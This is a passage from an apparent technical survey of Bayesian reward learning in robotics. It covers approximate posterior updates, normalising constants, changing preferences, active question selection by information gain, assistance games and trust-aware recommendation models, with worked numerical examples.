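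MCMC can handle more weights than a grid can, but it needs many steps, and each step may require the robot to solve a planning problem for the proposed weights. After each new response, the robot also has to rerun the walk or reweight the old samples. The main source of error is stopping the walk too early. If the belief has several separate peaks, a short walk may never leave the first one it finds.

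A *Gaussian approximation* stores only a mean and a covariance matrix. After each response, the robot finds the peak of the new belief and uses the curvature there to set the spread. If the prior on w is Gaussian with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2, one choice of G at β = 2 moves the peak to 0.43 and narrows the standard deviation to 0.19. The update takes little computation even with dozens of weights, but a Gaussian has only one peak, so it misrepresents a belief split between two explanations. It also ignores limits on the weights, so about 1% of the prior in this example lies outside the range from 0 to 1.

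### Learning from a push while the arm is moving

A robot arm has about a second to respond to a push, which is too short for most of these calculations. Bajcsy, O'Malley and colleagues therefore keep only the most probable θ and update it with a single gradient step (*Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, 2017).

As in the earlier model of corrections, the robot bends its planned trajectory ξ_R to follow the push. The likelihood of the result, ξ_H, is proportional to exp(θ · Φ(ξ_H) − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²), where Φ adds up the features along a trajectory and the λ term accounts for the effort of pushing. To turn this into a probability, the robot would have to sum over every trajectory the person might have wanted. Bajcsy and colleagues approximate that sum by expanding the exponent around ξ_R, a technique known as Laplace's method. They also assume a Gaussian prior with variance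 α. The most probable θ, written θ̂, then follows a short rule:

θ̂ ← θ̂ + α[Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)].

If the push brings a cup closer to the table, the robot increases the weight on staying close to the table and replans the rest of the motion. Apart from the replanning, the update takes one subtraction per feature.

The main error is that the robot does not track how uncertain its estimate is. The approximate likelihood has an exponent that is linear in θ, so even an exact Bayesian update would shift the Gaussian belief without narrowing it. The hundredth correction therefore moves the estimate as far as an identical first correction did.

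Bajcsy and colleagues tested the rule with ten people and a seven-jointed robot arm that carried a cup. The arm tilted the cup, held it too high or passed it over a laptop, and participants had to correct the arm by pushing it. They used less force and spent less time pushing the learning arm than an arm that yielded to each push and then returned to its original path. They also rated the learning arm 5.1 out of 7 for understanding what they wanted, against 1.7 for the other arm, but found it no more predictable. The test was easy for the learner because the experimenters set the goal, every participant had a technical background, and each task had only one unknown weight.

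*Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) compared the gradient rule with a full belief over two possible values of θ. When the simulated person followed the robot's feedback model, normalised regret was 0.62 for the gradient rule and 0.55 for the full belief. Giving up the full belief therefore raised regret only slightly, but a full belief has little room to improve on the gradient rule when θ has only two possible values.

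With several features, accidental changes become a more serious problem. Someone who pulls a cup down towards the table may also pull it towards their own body, and the gradient rule then raises both weights. Losey and colleagues instead update only the weight of the feature that the push changed most. Under their rule, a simulated person who made such accidental changes had to correct the arm during 3.56 time steps on average, compared with 5.24 under the original rule. When the person's corrections were perfect, the two rules produced identical behaviour.

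### The sum that changes with θ

The Bayesian update contains two sums, and the robot can avoid only one of them easily. The denominator in Bayes' rule runs over all values of θ, so it is the same for each of them and cancels when Metropolis-Hastings compares two values. The denominator in the Boltzmann rule runs over everything the person could have done:

Z(θ) = Σ exp(β R(ξ; θ)), over all trajectories ξ.

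Z(θ) measures how good the person's alternatives were under θ, so it is larger when θ gives high reward to many of the available trajectories. Without it, the robot cannot distinguish a good choice from an ordinary one.

For plans F and G at β = 2, Z is 6.44 at w = 0.2 and w = 0.8, but 5.44 at w = 0.5. Suppose the robot leaves Z out of the update and the person picks G and then F. The factors for the two choices are then exp(2(1 − w)) and exp(2w), and their product is exp(2) for every w. The belief returns to 1/3 on each value, so the robot misses the evidence for w = 0.5 that dividing by Z would have given it.

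Hoegerman and Losey (2023), in *Reward Learning with Intractable Normalizing Functions*, show that dropping Z is rarely safe. If the reward is linear and θ has length 1, Z is constant only when the features of all possible trajectories form a sphere centred on zero. In their example, a person shows a robot how to push a box to a goal. A robot that ignores Z does not account for the fact that someone who wanted the box as far away as possible would have pushed harder, so it may infer that the person wants this and push the box off the table.

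When there are too many trajectories to add up, a robot can estimate Z from a random sample of them. This works better for unreliable people, because at high β a few excellent trajectories dominate the sum and a small sample will probably miss them. Other methods replace Z with its largest term, and Hoegerman and Losey prove that the resulting error vanishes as β grows. Their proof assumes that each θ has a single best trajectory. At w = 0.5, F and G tie for best, so Z is twice its largest term however reliable the person is. A robot using the largest term would treat a choice of G as equally strong evidence for w = 0.2 and w = 0.5.

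The *double Metropolis-Hastings* method, which Hoegerman and Losey adapted from statistics, avoids computing Z at all. When the robot proposes a new value θ′, it also generates an imaginary trajectory ξ′ that a person with parameters θ′ might have given. To do this it runs a smaller random walk over trajectories, in which θ′ stays fixed and Z(θ′) therefore cancels. For a single demonstration ξ, the robot then uses this ratio to decide whether to accept θ′:

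[P(θ′) P(ξ | θ′) P(ξ′ | θ)] / [P(θ) P(ξ | θ) P(ξ′ | θ′)].

Z(θ) and Z(θ′) each appear once above the line and once below it, so both cancel. With equal priors, what remains is

exp(β{[R(ξ; θ′) − R(ξ; θ)] − [R(ξ′; θ′) − R(ξ′; θ)]}).

The robot favours θ′ if θ′ raises the reward of the real demonstration by more than that of the imaginary one. In the box example, "as far as possible" gives the real push a decent reward but the imaginary harder push a much larger one, so the robot will probably reject this θ′.

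The method's accuracy depends on running the inner random walk long enough for ξ′ to be a fair sample of what such a person would do. A longer walk takes more time, and the robot needs a model to predict the outcome of each imagined trajectory. On a small example, double Metropolis-Hastings took 20% longer than the sampling and largest-term methods for the same number of outer steps.

Hoegerman and Losey simulated 100 people in each of three tasks, in which a robot pushed a box, closed a door or poured coffee. Each simulated person gave three demonstrations, at a β of either 5 or 25. Double Metropolis-Hastings had the smallest average error in the weights in all six combinations of task and β, and ignoring Z had the largest. But the simulated people chose by the Boltzmann rule, so the best approximation to that rule had an advantage.

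A user study gave a similar result. Ten participants, eight of whom had used robots before, watched an ideal motion and then corrected a robot arm to match it. When the learner treated their corrections as a connected sequence, double Metropolis-Hastings gave lower weight error and lower regret than each alternative. The researchers compared the methods fairly by running them all on the same recorded corrections, but the study doesn't show how people would have reacted to a robot that was learning as they pushed.

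### When one response depends on another

Multiplying likelihoods is correct only if the responses are independent once θ is known. Suppose the person picks G, the robot fails to register the answer, and the person repeats it. The person would have repeated the answer whatever w is, so the belief in w = 0.2 should stay at 0.512. A robot that counts the repetition as a new choice uses the same evidence twice and raises that belief to 0.660. In general, the second factor in the product should be the probability of the second response given θ *and* the first response.

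Successive corrections to one motion are rarely independent. A person who keeps a hand on the arm for two seconds might produce dozens of "corrections" while making a single complaint. Both versions of the gradient rule treat each correction as independent, so a long push can move the weights much further than the person intended.

When responses depend on each other, interpreting one alone can also be misleading. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (Li, Canberk and colleagues, 2021) describes two robot arms carrying a bag of groceries towards a wet patch on a table. The person can push only one arm at a time. Pushing one arm away from the patch squeezes the bag between the arms, which the person then has to fix with another push. A robot that interprets the first push in isolation will infer that the person wants the bag squeezed.

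Li and colleagues score the whole sequence of K corrections together:

D(θ) = Σ δ^(K−t) R(ξ_t; θ) − λ Σ ‖a_t‖²,

where ξ_t is the trajectory after correction t, a_t is the push, and δ gives less weight to earlier trajectories when it is below 1. The likelihood is proportional to exp(D), and the robot divides it by the highest value that a person with parameters θ could have reached with K corrections. This division makes effort informative. If the pushes would have been pointless under some θ, a person with that θ could have scored higher by pushing less, so the likelihood is low. Finding the best possible sequence is slow, but it doesn't depend on what the person does. The robot can therefore search in advance for many values of θ and store the answers.

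In an online navigation task and an in-person task with robot arms, this method did better than one that treats corrections as independent. It also did better than one that uses only the final trajectory and so can't help until the task is over. In Hoegerman and Losey's user study, weight error was also lower when the learner treated corrections as connected, and participants often seemed to be fixing something their previous correction had spoiled.

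### When preferences change

The recursive update treats θ as fixed, so an answer from last year counts as much as one from this morning. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* states this assumption and notes that it could be relaxed by modelling how preferences change or by giving less weight to old comparisons.

With a *transition model*, the robot adjusts its belief between responses in case the person's w has changed. Suppose there is a 10% chance before each response that w is redrawn at random from the three values. The robot then multiplies its belief in each value by 0.9 and adds 0.033 before applying Bayes' rule.

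The transition model makes a large difference after a long run of consistent answers. Suppose the person picks G ten times, then buys cheap plates and starts picking F. With the fixed-preference update, the person has to pick F 18 times in a row before w = 0.8 becomes the most probable value. With the transition model, three times is enough. The drawback is that some doubt always remains, even about people who haven't changed. After the ten choices of G, the belief in w = 0.2 is 0.91 instead of 0.99.

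*Forgetting* is simpler, because the robot doesn't have to model how preferences move. Each time a new response arrives, the robot multiplies the log-likelihood of every old one by a fixed factor. With a factor of 0.9, the accumulated evidence never exceeds the equivalent of ten new responses. The factor is hard to choose. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) describes the trade-off for people whose movements change as they get used to a robot. If the robot forgets too slowly, its estimates lag behind the person, but if it forgets too quickly, it discards useful data and its estimates become noisier. In the paper's simulations, a learned rate of forgetting did almost as well as the true one and better than no forgetting. A robot tracking changing weights instead of changing movements faces the same trade-off.

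How long a learner should remember past responses also depends on whether preferences change suddenly or gradually. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024), on training language models with dated comparisons, assumes only an upper limit on how much the reward can change, so it allows sudden jumps. *PEARL* (2026) tests a gradual shift that ends after three rounds of training. By the tenth round, its method was 3.6 points ahead of a learner that always took the option that looked best, because it had kept exploring while preferences were changing. The paper excludes endless drift as unrealistic because it holds that preferences settle in practice. That may be true of many tastes, but how rushed a person is at the dinner table can change every evening.

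### One reward behind four kinds of feedback

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) infers a single reward function from comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and emergency stops together, using neural networks instead of hand-chosen features.

One network, the *encoder*, takes a state and an action and outputs a mean and a variance for the reward there. All four kinds of feedback share this encoder, but each has its own likelihood. Ratings, for example, depend on where a trajectory's reward falls among a series of cut-off points. In each training step, the computer draws a batch of feedback, samples rewards from the encoder's Gaussians, and calculates how probable those rewards make the feedback. It then adjusts the networks to increase

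expected log-likelihood of the feedback − distance of the belief from the prior,

where the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. This quantity is known as the *evidence lower bound*. Raising it brings the Gaussians closer to the true posterior, an approach called *variational inference*. The method is *amortised* because a single network supplies the belief for every state, so there is no separate calculation for each one.

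Demonstrations and stops depend on Q-values, which normally require solving a planning problem for each candidate reward. Baur and colleagues train a second network to estimate the Q-values, with an extra term that keeps the estimates consistent with the encoder's rewards. On small grid worlds, their method performed at least comparably to MCMC and took about 5 seconds to train, while MCMC took about 155 seconds.

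The likelihoods determine how much a rating counts relative to a demonstration, but the designer still has to set the assumed noise in each kind of feedback and tune the weights on the prior and consistency terms. The main approximation error comes from the independent Gaussians, which can represent uncertainty about the value of each of two states but not the belief that exactly one of them is valuable. New feedback also requires more training, whereas the table-clearing robot needed only one multiplication to update its belief.

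Baur and colleagues simulated all the feedback, then trained a new agent on the inferred reward. In the table below, 0 is the score of random behaviour and 100 is roughly the score of an agent trained on the true reward. Each score is an average over ten runs.

| Task | Comparisons | Demonstrations | Ratings | Stops | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 59.2 | 80.4 | 41.1 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
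| Grid with sparse reward | 80.0 | 95.0 | 58.8 | 90.0 | 100.0 |
| Grid with a trap | 78.3 | 46.5 | 60.4 | 46.1 | 95.3 |
| Acrobot (swinging up a two-link pendulum) | 74.4 | 99.7 | 99.2 | 99.5 | 97.9 |
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 92.2 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 96.5 | 100.0 |
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | 47.5 | 115.7 | 56.6 | 69.3 | 93.5 |

Joint inference also did much better than averaging separately trained reward models, the approach that gave Metz and colleagues mixed results. Averaging scored 54.9 on the cliff grid, 47.3 on the trap grid and 59.9 on LunarLander.

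Combining all four kinds of feedback beat using a single kind partly because it provided more data, since the last column uses all the responses from the other four. Baur and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same total number of responses for every combination. All four kinds together then scored 52.9 on the sparse grid and 46.3 on the trap grid, while comparisons alone scored 70.0 and 74.5. On the cliff grid, the best pair scored 99.1 and all four together scored 61.9. Someone who can collect just 64 responses may therefore do better with one or two well-chosen kinds. In the three control tasks, splitting the total among the kinds did little harm.

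Combining types of feedback protected better against bad data. In one test, the simulated person pressed stop much less readily than the model assumed. A learner that used only stops kept 35% of its normal score on the cliff grid and 22% on the sparse grid, while the combined learner kept 100% and 90%. Misleading comparisons or ratings lowered the combined learner's score by at most about 10% on these two grids.

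Demonstrations were the exception. When the model assumed near-expert demonstrations (β = 10) but the demonstrator acted almost at random (β = 0.1), the combined learner kept only 38% to 50% of its score. Each action in a demonstration adds a factor to the likelihood, so a high assumed β lets a few bad demonstrations outweigh a large amount of sound feedback.

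## Choosing which question to ask

A robot that asks questions has to judge each question before the person answers. It can do this with the same feedback model it uses to interpret responses, by working out how likely each answer is and what its beliefs about the reward parameters would be afterwards.

### Averaging over the possible answers

In the earlier example, with β = 2 and a uniform belief, suppose the robot is considering whether to ask the person to choose between F and G. It first averages each answer's likelihood over its belief, which makes the two answers equally likely. It then applies Bayes' rule to each answer as if the person had given it. G would lead to the belief already worked out (0.512, 0.333 and 0.154), and F would lead to the same probabilities in reverse order.

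To compare these beliefs with the current one, the robot needs a measure of uncertainty. The usual choice is *entropy*,

H = −Σ b(θ) ln b(θ),

where b(θ) is the belief in θ. Entropy is 0 when the robot is certain and grows as the belief spreads out. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. The *information gain* of a question is the expected fall in entropy:

gain = H(current belief) − Σ P(answer) × H(belief after that answer),

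where the sum runs over the possible answers. The uniform belief has an entropy of 1.099 nats. Either answer would lower it to 0.997, so the gain is about 0.10 nats. A two-way question can never gain more than ln 2, or 0.69 nats. This one falls well short because the person makes mistakes, and because someone with w = 0.5 answers at random.

If the robot's belief and feedback model are right, the entropy of a belief is its expected log loss. In that case, a robot that maximises information gain also minimises the expected log loss after the next answer.

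### Why an unpredictable answer is not enough

An earlier method, *volume removal*, leaves out the rescaling step in Bayes' rule. When the robot multiplies its belief by the likelihood of an answer, the total probability drops below 1, and the size of the drop is the "volume" that the answer removes. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) used this quantity to choose questions about driving. The expected volume removed is 1 − Σ P(answer)², which is highest when the robot considers every answer equally likely.

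This sounds sensible, but it goes wrong even on the dinner table. Here are the scores of four questions the robot could ask once the trolley plan M is available:

| Question | Probability of each answer | Volume removed | Information gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| F or G? | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.101 |
| F or F? | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.500 | 0 |
| F or M? | 0.41 / 0.59 | 0.483 | 0.039 |
| G or M? | 0.40 / 0.60 | 0.482 | 0.018 |

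Comparing F with itself teaches the robot nothing, yet it ties for the best score under volume removal. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) prove in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* that a question with identical options always achieves the maximum. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Asking Easy Questions* that volume removal had worked in practice because the search for the best question usually stops at some other local optimum. Even then, the options may be almost the same. In their example, a robot that is unsure how fast to reach for a plate, anywhere from 0 to 10 metres per second, asks whether 4.9 or 5.1 would be better.

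Information gain avoids this because the same quantity can be written in another way:

gain = H(answer) − average over θ of H(answer, given θ).

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about the answer, and the second is the person's uncertainty when answering. For F against G, the gain is 0.693 − 0.592 = 0.101. For F against F, both terms are 0.693, so the gain is 0. The best questions are those the person can answer confidently but whose answers the robot can't predict. The robot doesn't need a separate rule for making questions easy if the feedback model correctly describes which questions people find hard.

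Another remedy is to let the person say "about equal". Bıyık and colleagues model this with a threshold δ, the smallest difference in scaled reward that the person notices:

P(F) = 1 / (1 + exp(δ + βR(G) − βR(F))),

P(about equal) = (exp(2δ) − 1) × P(F) × P(G).

With δ = 1, the third answer raises the information gain of F against G from 0.101 to 0.120 nats, because people with w = 0.5 now have an answer that fits them. It also fixes volume removal in this example, which now scores F against G higher (0.66) than F against F (0.64).

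Bıyık and colleagues compared the two methods on four simulated tasks, including driving and reaching with a robot arm, using 100 random reward functions and a pool of 500,000 candidate questions. The robot learned faster with information gain in every task, with or without the "about equal" option. It also received fewer wrong answers, especially early on. The simulated people answered according to the robot's feedback model, so the questions that the model predicted would be easy were easy for them.

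The user study is better evidence on that point, although its samples were small. Fifteen people answered questions about a simulated car and a simulated throwing robot, and twelve answered questions about a real robot arm. Each person got 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced them. They rated the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005), as the model predicted, and in the two simulated tasks they reported significantly fewer pairs that they couldn't tell apart. They also preferred the robot's final behaviour learned through information gain in both simulated tasks (p < 0.05).

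Easy questions may have a social drawback. Bıyık and colleagues mention later work by Habibian and co-authors, who found that such questions can make people think the robot hasn't understood what it has already learned.

### What the guarantee covers

Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable, since the right follow-up depends on the answers so far. Robots therefore choose greedily, asking whichever question scores best now. For volume removal, Sadigh and colleagues proved that a greedy robot removes at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best adaptive strategy if it may ask ln(1/ε) times as many questions. For example, asking about three times as many questions guarantees at least 95% of the best strategy's volume.

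Computing each question also takes time. In one of Bıyık and colleagues' studies, participants complained about waiting roughly 45 seconds for each new question. Bıyık and Sadigh's *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2018) reduces the waiting by generating questions in batches of b. In its *successive elimination* method, the robot starts with a larger set of good questions, finds the two that are most alike, discards the less informative one, and repeats this until b are left. This keeps the batch varied, whereas the b highest-scoring questions tend to be near copies of each other.

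The guarantee for batches of b questions requires b × ln(1/ε) times as many questions, or 30 times as many for 95% with batches of ten. It is this loose because the proof assumes that only the best question in each batch removes any volume. *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* replaces volume removal with information gain, but larger batches still make worse use of each answer because the robot chooses every question in a batch before seeing any of the answers.

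Both guarantees depend on conditions that no real system fully meets. The person's mistakes must follow the assumed noise model exactly, and the robot must use that same model in its updates, though Bıyık and Sadigh's program uses a simpler approximation for speed. The samples must represent the belief without error, and the search must find the best question among all those the robot could ask, not just those in its pool.

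Even under these conditions, the guarantee does not ensure that the belief ends up close to the true θ. A robot that compares F with itself ten times halves the remaining volume each time, leaving less than a thousandth of the original, but the robot still gives each value of w a probability of 1/3. Bıyık and colleagues therefore concede that the result provides little information about how well the robot learns.

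Information gain has no such guarantee. Bıyık and colleagues claimed one in 2019, but their later article states that none applies. The standard proof requires diminishing returns, meaning that a question never becomes more useful as answers come in. Information gain can violate this condition after a surprising answer. If the person has picked G three times in a row, asking again about F and G would gain 0.037 nats. If they then pick F, the gain from asking once more rises to 0.056 nats. The case for using information gain is therefore based on how well it performs in experiments.

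### Asking only about what changes the behaviour

Information gain counts any reduction in uncertainty about θ, even one that makes no difference to what the robot does. Suppose the robot has ruled out w = 0.2 and gives 0.5 and 0.8 equal probability. If F and G are the only plans, the robot can choose F without asking, because F is at least as good as G for both values. Asking about F and G would still gain 0.04 nats, so a robot that maximises information gain would ask.

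In *Bayesian Active Learning for Collaborative Task Specification Using Equivalence Regions*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2019) group together all the weights that lead to the same best path. The robot keeps a belief over these groups and looks for questions that will lower the probability of the wrong ones. They tested the method with simulated users of a vehicle in an industrial building, where real people had drawn roads, speed limits and areas to avoid. The method found the right group within 30 questions in 70% of trials, compared with 40% for volume removal. The groups varied greatly in size, and volume removal's questions often reduced the volume of possible weights without changing the groups' probabilities much.

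Finding every group is intractable for large problems, so the robot has to sample some of the groups instead. The maximum-regret method, which Wilde and colleagues published a year later, shows the person two plans, each of which would be a serious mistake if the other were right. But it has to find the best plan for each set of weights it considers, which can be slow.

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let the designer decide which differences matter. (An *acquisition function* is the score by which a robot ranks possible questions.) The designer supplies a function f(θ, θ′) that is high when two sets of reward parameters are equivalent for the purpose at hand. The robot then picks the question that maximises

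Σ P(answer) × average of f(θ, θ′),

where θ and θ′ are two independent draws from the belief after that answer. If every pair of draws already agrees on what matters, no question can improve the score, even if the weights themselves are still uncertain. The robot can compute the average by reweighting samples from its current belief, so it doesn't have to draw new ones for every imagined answer. With a particular choice of f, the score reduces to information gain.

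They tried several versions of f. One checks whether the two reward functions predict the same answers to a set of questions, and another whether they rank a set of trajectories similarly. In each experiment, the robot learned in one setting and the experimenters tested the reward in another:

- In an artificial task with 15 features, the features had a different distribution at test time.
- A simulated feeding robot learned where to place a spoon using one model of arm, for later use on a different one.
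- A program learned what counts as good writing from comments on a veterinary forum, and the test used comments on a philosophy forum.

The new method beat information gain on the alignment measures in all three tasks, by up to 85%. All the answers were simulated, and about 95% of them agreed with the true reward. The obvious choice of f was not always the best one, since on the forum task the version that matched answers did better than the ranking version even on the ranking measure.

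These gains depend on knowing where the robot will use the reward, so the questions or trajectories inside f have to resemble that setting. A robot that has stopped asking because F beats G will be poorly prepared when the trolley arrives, because the best plan is then M for w = 0.5 and F for w = 0.8. In a home that changes often, some information that looks wasted may be useful later, so plain information gain is a reasonable choice when the designer can't predict future tasks.

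### The cost of asking

Because every question takes some of the person's time, Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain, and the robot stops asking when the best remaining question scores below zero. If the penalty is 0.05 nats per question and the person keeps picking G, the successive gains from asking about F and G are 0.101, 0.083, 0.057 and 0.037, so the robot stops after three answers. If the person picks G and then F, the next question's gain is 0.089 nats and the robot continues.

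They prove that this stopping rule is optimal, but only compared with sequences of questions fixed in advance. A robot that chooses each question based on earlier answers can sometimes do better. For example, asking whether the person is hosting a party might be slightly more trouble than the answer alone is worth, but still worthwhile if the answer shows which easy question to ask next.

The robot can also ask fewer questions if it sees a demonstration first. In Bıyık and colleagues' simulations, a robot that had seen one demonstration learned as much from 10 questions as a robot without one learned from 20 to 35, depending on the task. A demonstration is equally informative at any point, but seeing it first lets the robot ask about whatever it left unclear. More demonstrations didn't always help, and in the arm task, where good demonstrations are hard to give, starting with three was worse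 than starting with one.

A harder problem is that information gain doesn't measure how well the table gets cleared, which is what the person cares about. A question with an information gain of 0.10 nats raises the expected reward of the next clearing from 0.50 to 0.61 when only F and G are available. When the trolley is also available, the question has the same information gain, but M remains the best plan after either answer, so the expected reward stays at 0.70. The value of asking also depends on how often the robot will use the answer. If interrupting the person reduces the reward by 0.15, the question isn't worth asking for one dinner without the trolley, but it is for two.

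*Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (Vats, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) makes this kind of comparison across a series of jobs. The robot can do a job itself, ask the person to do it, ask them to teach it a new skill, or ask how they want the job done. It counts the effort each request takes from the person, plus a penalty for doing a job the wrong way. The planner treats a new skill like a warehouse that a company pays to open once and then uses to serve many customers, so it can use fast approximate methods from operations research.

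Before asking about a preference, the robot estimates the total cost of finishing all the remaining jobs with what it knows now. It then imagines each possible answer, makes a new plan for each, and averages the costs. It asks if

cost of asking + expected cost after the answer ≤ cost of the current plan.

Asking how to hold mugs can be worthwhile when many mugs are coming, but not when only one is left. Total costs were 12% to 20% lower than with the best competing method in simulated tasks, and 23% lower when a real robot and a person packed objects from a conveyor belt. However, the method looks only one question ahead and assumes the robot can learn each preference from a single answer. It also needs a cost for each kind of request, which is hard to set because it requires weighing a person's attention against mistakes such as a badly held mug.

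### When the feedback model is wrong

Every method here predicts the person's answers with the feedback model, so an error in that model can lead the robot to choose questions that suit the model rather than the actual person, and then to misread the answers. Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of easy questions is only as good as their model of the person.

Small errors in a robot's estimate of how often a person answers correctly may do little harm. When Wilde and colleagues simulated people who answered correctly 70% or 85% of the time, a robot whose estimate was off by 10 percentage points learned about as well as one that was given the true figure. But the robot's model had the correct form for the person's mistakes and was wrong only about how common they were.

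A larger error can change which question looks best. Suppose the robot assumes that people always choose perfectly, while the person's β is really 2. It expects to gain 0.64 nats by asking about F and M and 0.46 by asking about F and G, so it asks about F and M. The true expected gain from that question is 0.04 nats, less than half the gain from asking about F and G. If the person picks F, the robot concludes that w must be 0.8, although someone with w = 0.5 would pick F 40% of the time. The entropy of its belief is then 0, so it expects no gain from further questions and stops asking.

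## Learning from a partner's actions during shared work

When a person and a robot clear a table together, the robot can learn the person's preferences without asking, because each of the person's actions is a choice among alternatives. But the person is also reacting to the robot. Someone who picks up the glasses may care about the glasses in particular, or may have noticed that the robot has already taken all the plates.

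### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe this situation as a game in which both players receive the person's reward, but only the person knows its parameters. It is also called an *assistance game*. The game consists of:

- a set of states s, with actions a_H for the person and a_R for the robot;
- a transition rule T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), which gives the probability of each next state;
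- a set of possible reward parameters θ and a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ);
- a prior over the first state and θ, which both players know;
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The first state and the reward parameters θ are drawn at random, and only the person sees θ. At each step, the person and the robot both see the state, choose their actions, and then see what the other did. The robot's policy can depend on all the states and actions so far, but not on the rewards, so the robot has to learn about θ from what the person does. Because they share a score, the robot benefits from learning and the person benefits from helping it learn, even without a separate bonus for learning or helping.

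The best pair of policies has the highest expected total reward. Standard algorithms take doubly exponential time to find it in general cooperative games with private information, because each player has to allow for everything the other may have seen. In an assistance game, only θ is private. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore replace the two players with an imaginary coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the person a rule that assigns an action to every value of θ. The person takes the action assigned to their own θ, and the coordinator uses that action to update its belief about θ.

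This turns the game into a *partially observable Markov decision process*, a planning problem for one decision maker with a hidden state. The hidden state has one value for each combination of s and θ. Some optimal pair of policies therefore depends only on the current state and the robot's belief, so the robot can discard the history without losing reward.

The planning problem is still hard, partly because the coordinator has many rules to choose from. If the person can choose between plans F and G and w has three possible values, there are 2³ = 8 rules for the person. If the robot has two actions, the coordinator has 8 × 2 = 16 options at each step, although the person and robot have only four combinations of actions.

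Real households also have no coordinator. The solution is the best the two players could do if they agreed on a joint plan before the person saw θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that nobody can program a person to follow such a plan.

An example with office supplies shows how much a person's best action can depend on the robot. The person makes two items, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Someone with θ = 0.49 who was working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02, rather than one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that saw two staples would make 90 more, worth 45.9, while a robot that saw one of each would make 50 of each, worth 50. The person should therefore make one of each, giving up 0.02 on their own items to gain 4.1 on the robot's. A robot that assumed the person was working alone would misread this choice,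 because the person made it partly to teach the robot.

### What the likelihood has to include

The feedback model for shared work therefore has to supply

P(a_H | θ, state, what the robot has done, what the person expects the robot to do).

The robot's earlier actions determine which jobs are left. The person's expectations about the robot's next move also matter, because the two often act at once and the person has to choose before seeing that move. The robot has a record of its own actions, but its designer usually has to assume what the person expects.

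### Accepting or overriding a recommendation

Sometimes the robot only gives advice. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Adapting to Human Preferences on Trust in Human-Robot Teaming*, developed a feedback model for this case and tested it with 12 engineering students. Each student completed three missions and searched 40 sites in a simulated town for gunmen in each one. Before each search, a drone reported the chance of a threat, and the robot recommended either waiting for an armoured vehicle or going straight in. The vehicle protects the person but takes time to arrive. The reward has one unknown weight, as in the table-clearing example:

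reward = −w × health lost − (1 − w) × time lost.

The *bounded-rationality-disuse* model combines this reward with the person's trust in the robot, t, which is between 0 and 1. With probability t, the person simply follows the recommendation. Otherwise they make their own Boltzmann choice, which may turn out to match the recommendation. If q(w) is the Boltzmann probability of the recommended option, then

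P(accept | w) = t + (1 − t) q(w),

P(override | w) = (1 − t)(1 − q(w)).

The robot also tracks the person's trust. After each search, it checks whether the recommended action earned the person at least as much reward as the other action would have. If so, it adds to a success total, and if not, it adds to a failure total. Expected trust is the success total divided by the sum of both totals.

To see what the model does with a response, suppose the robot recommends the gentle plan G for the table, with β = 2 and a uniform belief:

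| Response | Trust | w = 0.2 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| accepts G | 0.2 | 0.453 | 0.333 | 0.214 |
| accepts G | 0.8 | 0.353 | 0.333 | 0.313 |
| overrides and uses F | any value below 1 | 0.154 | 0.333 | 0.512 |

An acceptance reveals less about the person's reward parameters w when the person trusts the robot more. An override is equally informative at any level of trust t, because the factor 1 − t is the same for every w and cancels in Bayes' rule. The model therefore treats every override as the person's own choice between the plans, as if they had never heard the recommendation.

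Earlier work used a "reverse-psychology" model, in which people who distrust the robot do the opposite of what it recommends. Under that model, an override has probability 1 − t for every w, so it would leave the belief at 1/3 on each value of w. Bhat and colleagues replaced the model because a robot that planned with it could manipulate the person's trust unless the designer added a reward for gaining trust. The new model avoids this problem when the robot and the person have the same values, which is a good reason to prefer it for planning but is not evidence about why people override the robot.

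The researchers compared three robots. The *non-learner* assumes that the person's weights match its own. The *non-adaptive learner* infers the person's weights and uses them to predict their trust and choices, but bases its recommendations on its own weights. The *adaptive learner* bases its recommendations on the inferred weights. Bhat, Lyons and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, ran two larger experiments in which each participant completed a mission with each robot. In one, 24 people worked with robots that started from a uniform prior. In the other, 30 people worked with robots whose prior came from earlier participants' data.

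| Prior | Measure | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | average trust | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Uniform | recommendations accepted, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Uniform | team score | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |
| Informed | average trust | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Informed | recommendations accepted, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Informed | team score | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |

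With the uniform prior, participants trusted and accepted the adaptive robot significantly more than the other two, and reported a lower workload with it. With the informed prior, the only significant difference was that people were more willing to rely on the non-learner than on the adaptive robot. Bhat and colleagues suggest that even small adjustments may have made the adaptive robot less predictable. Team scores did not differ significantly in either experiment.

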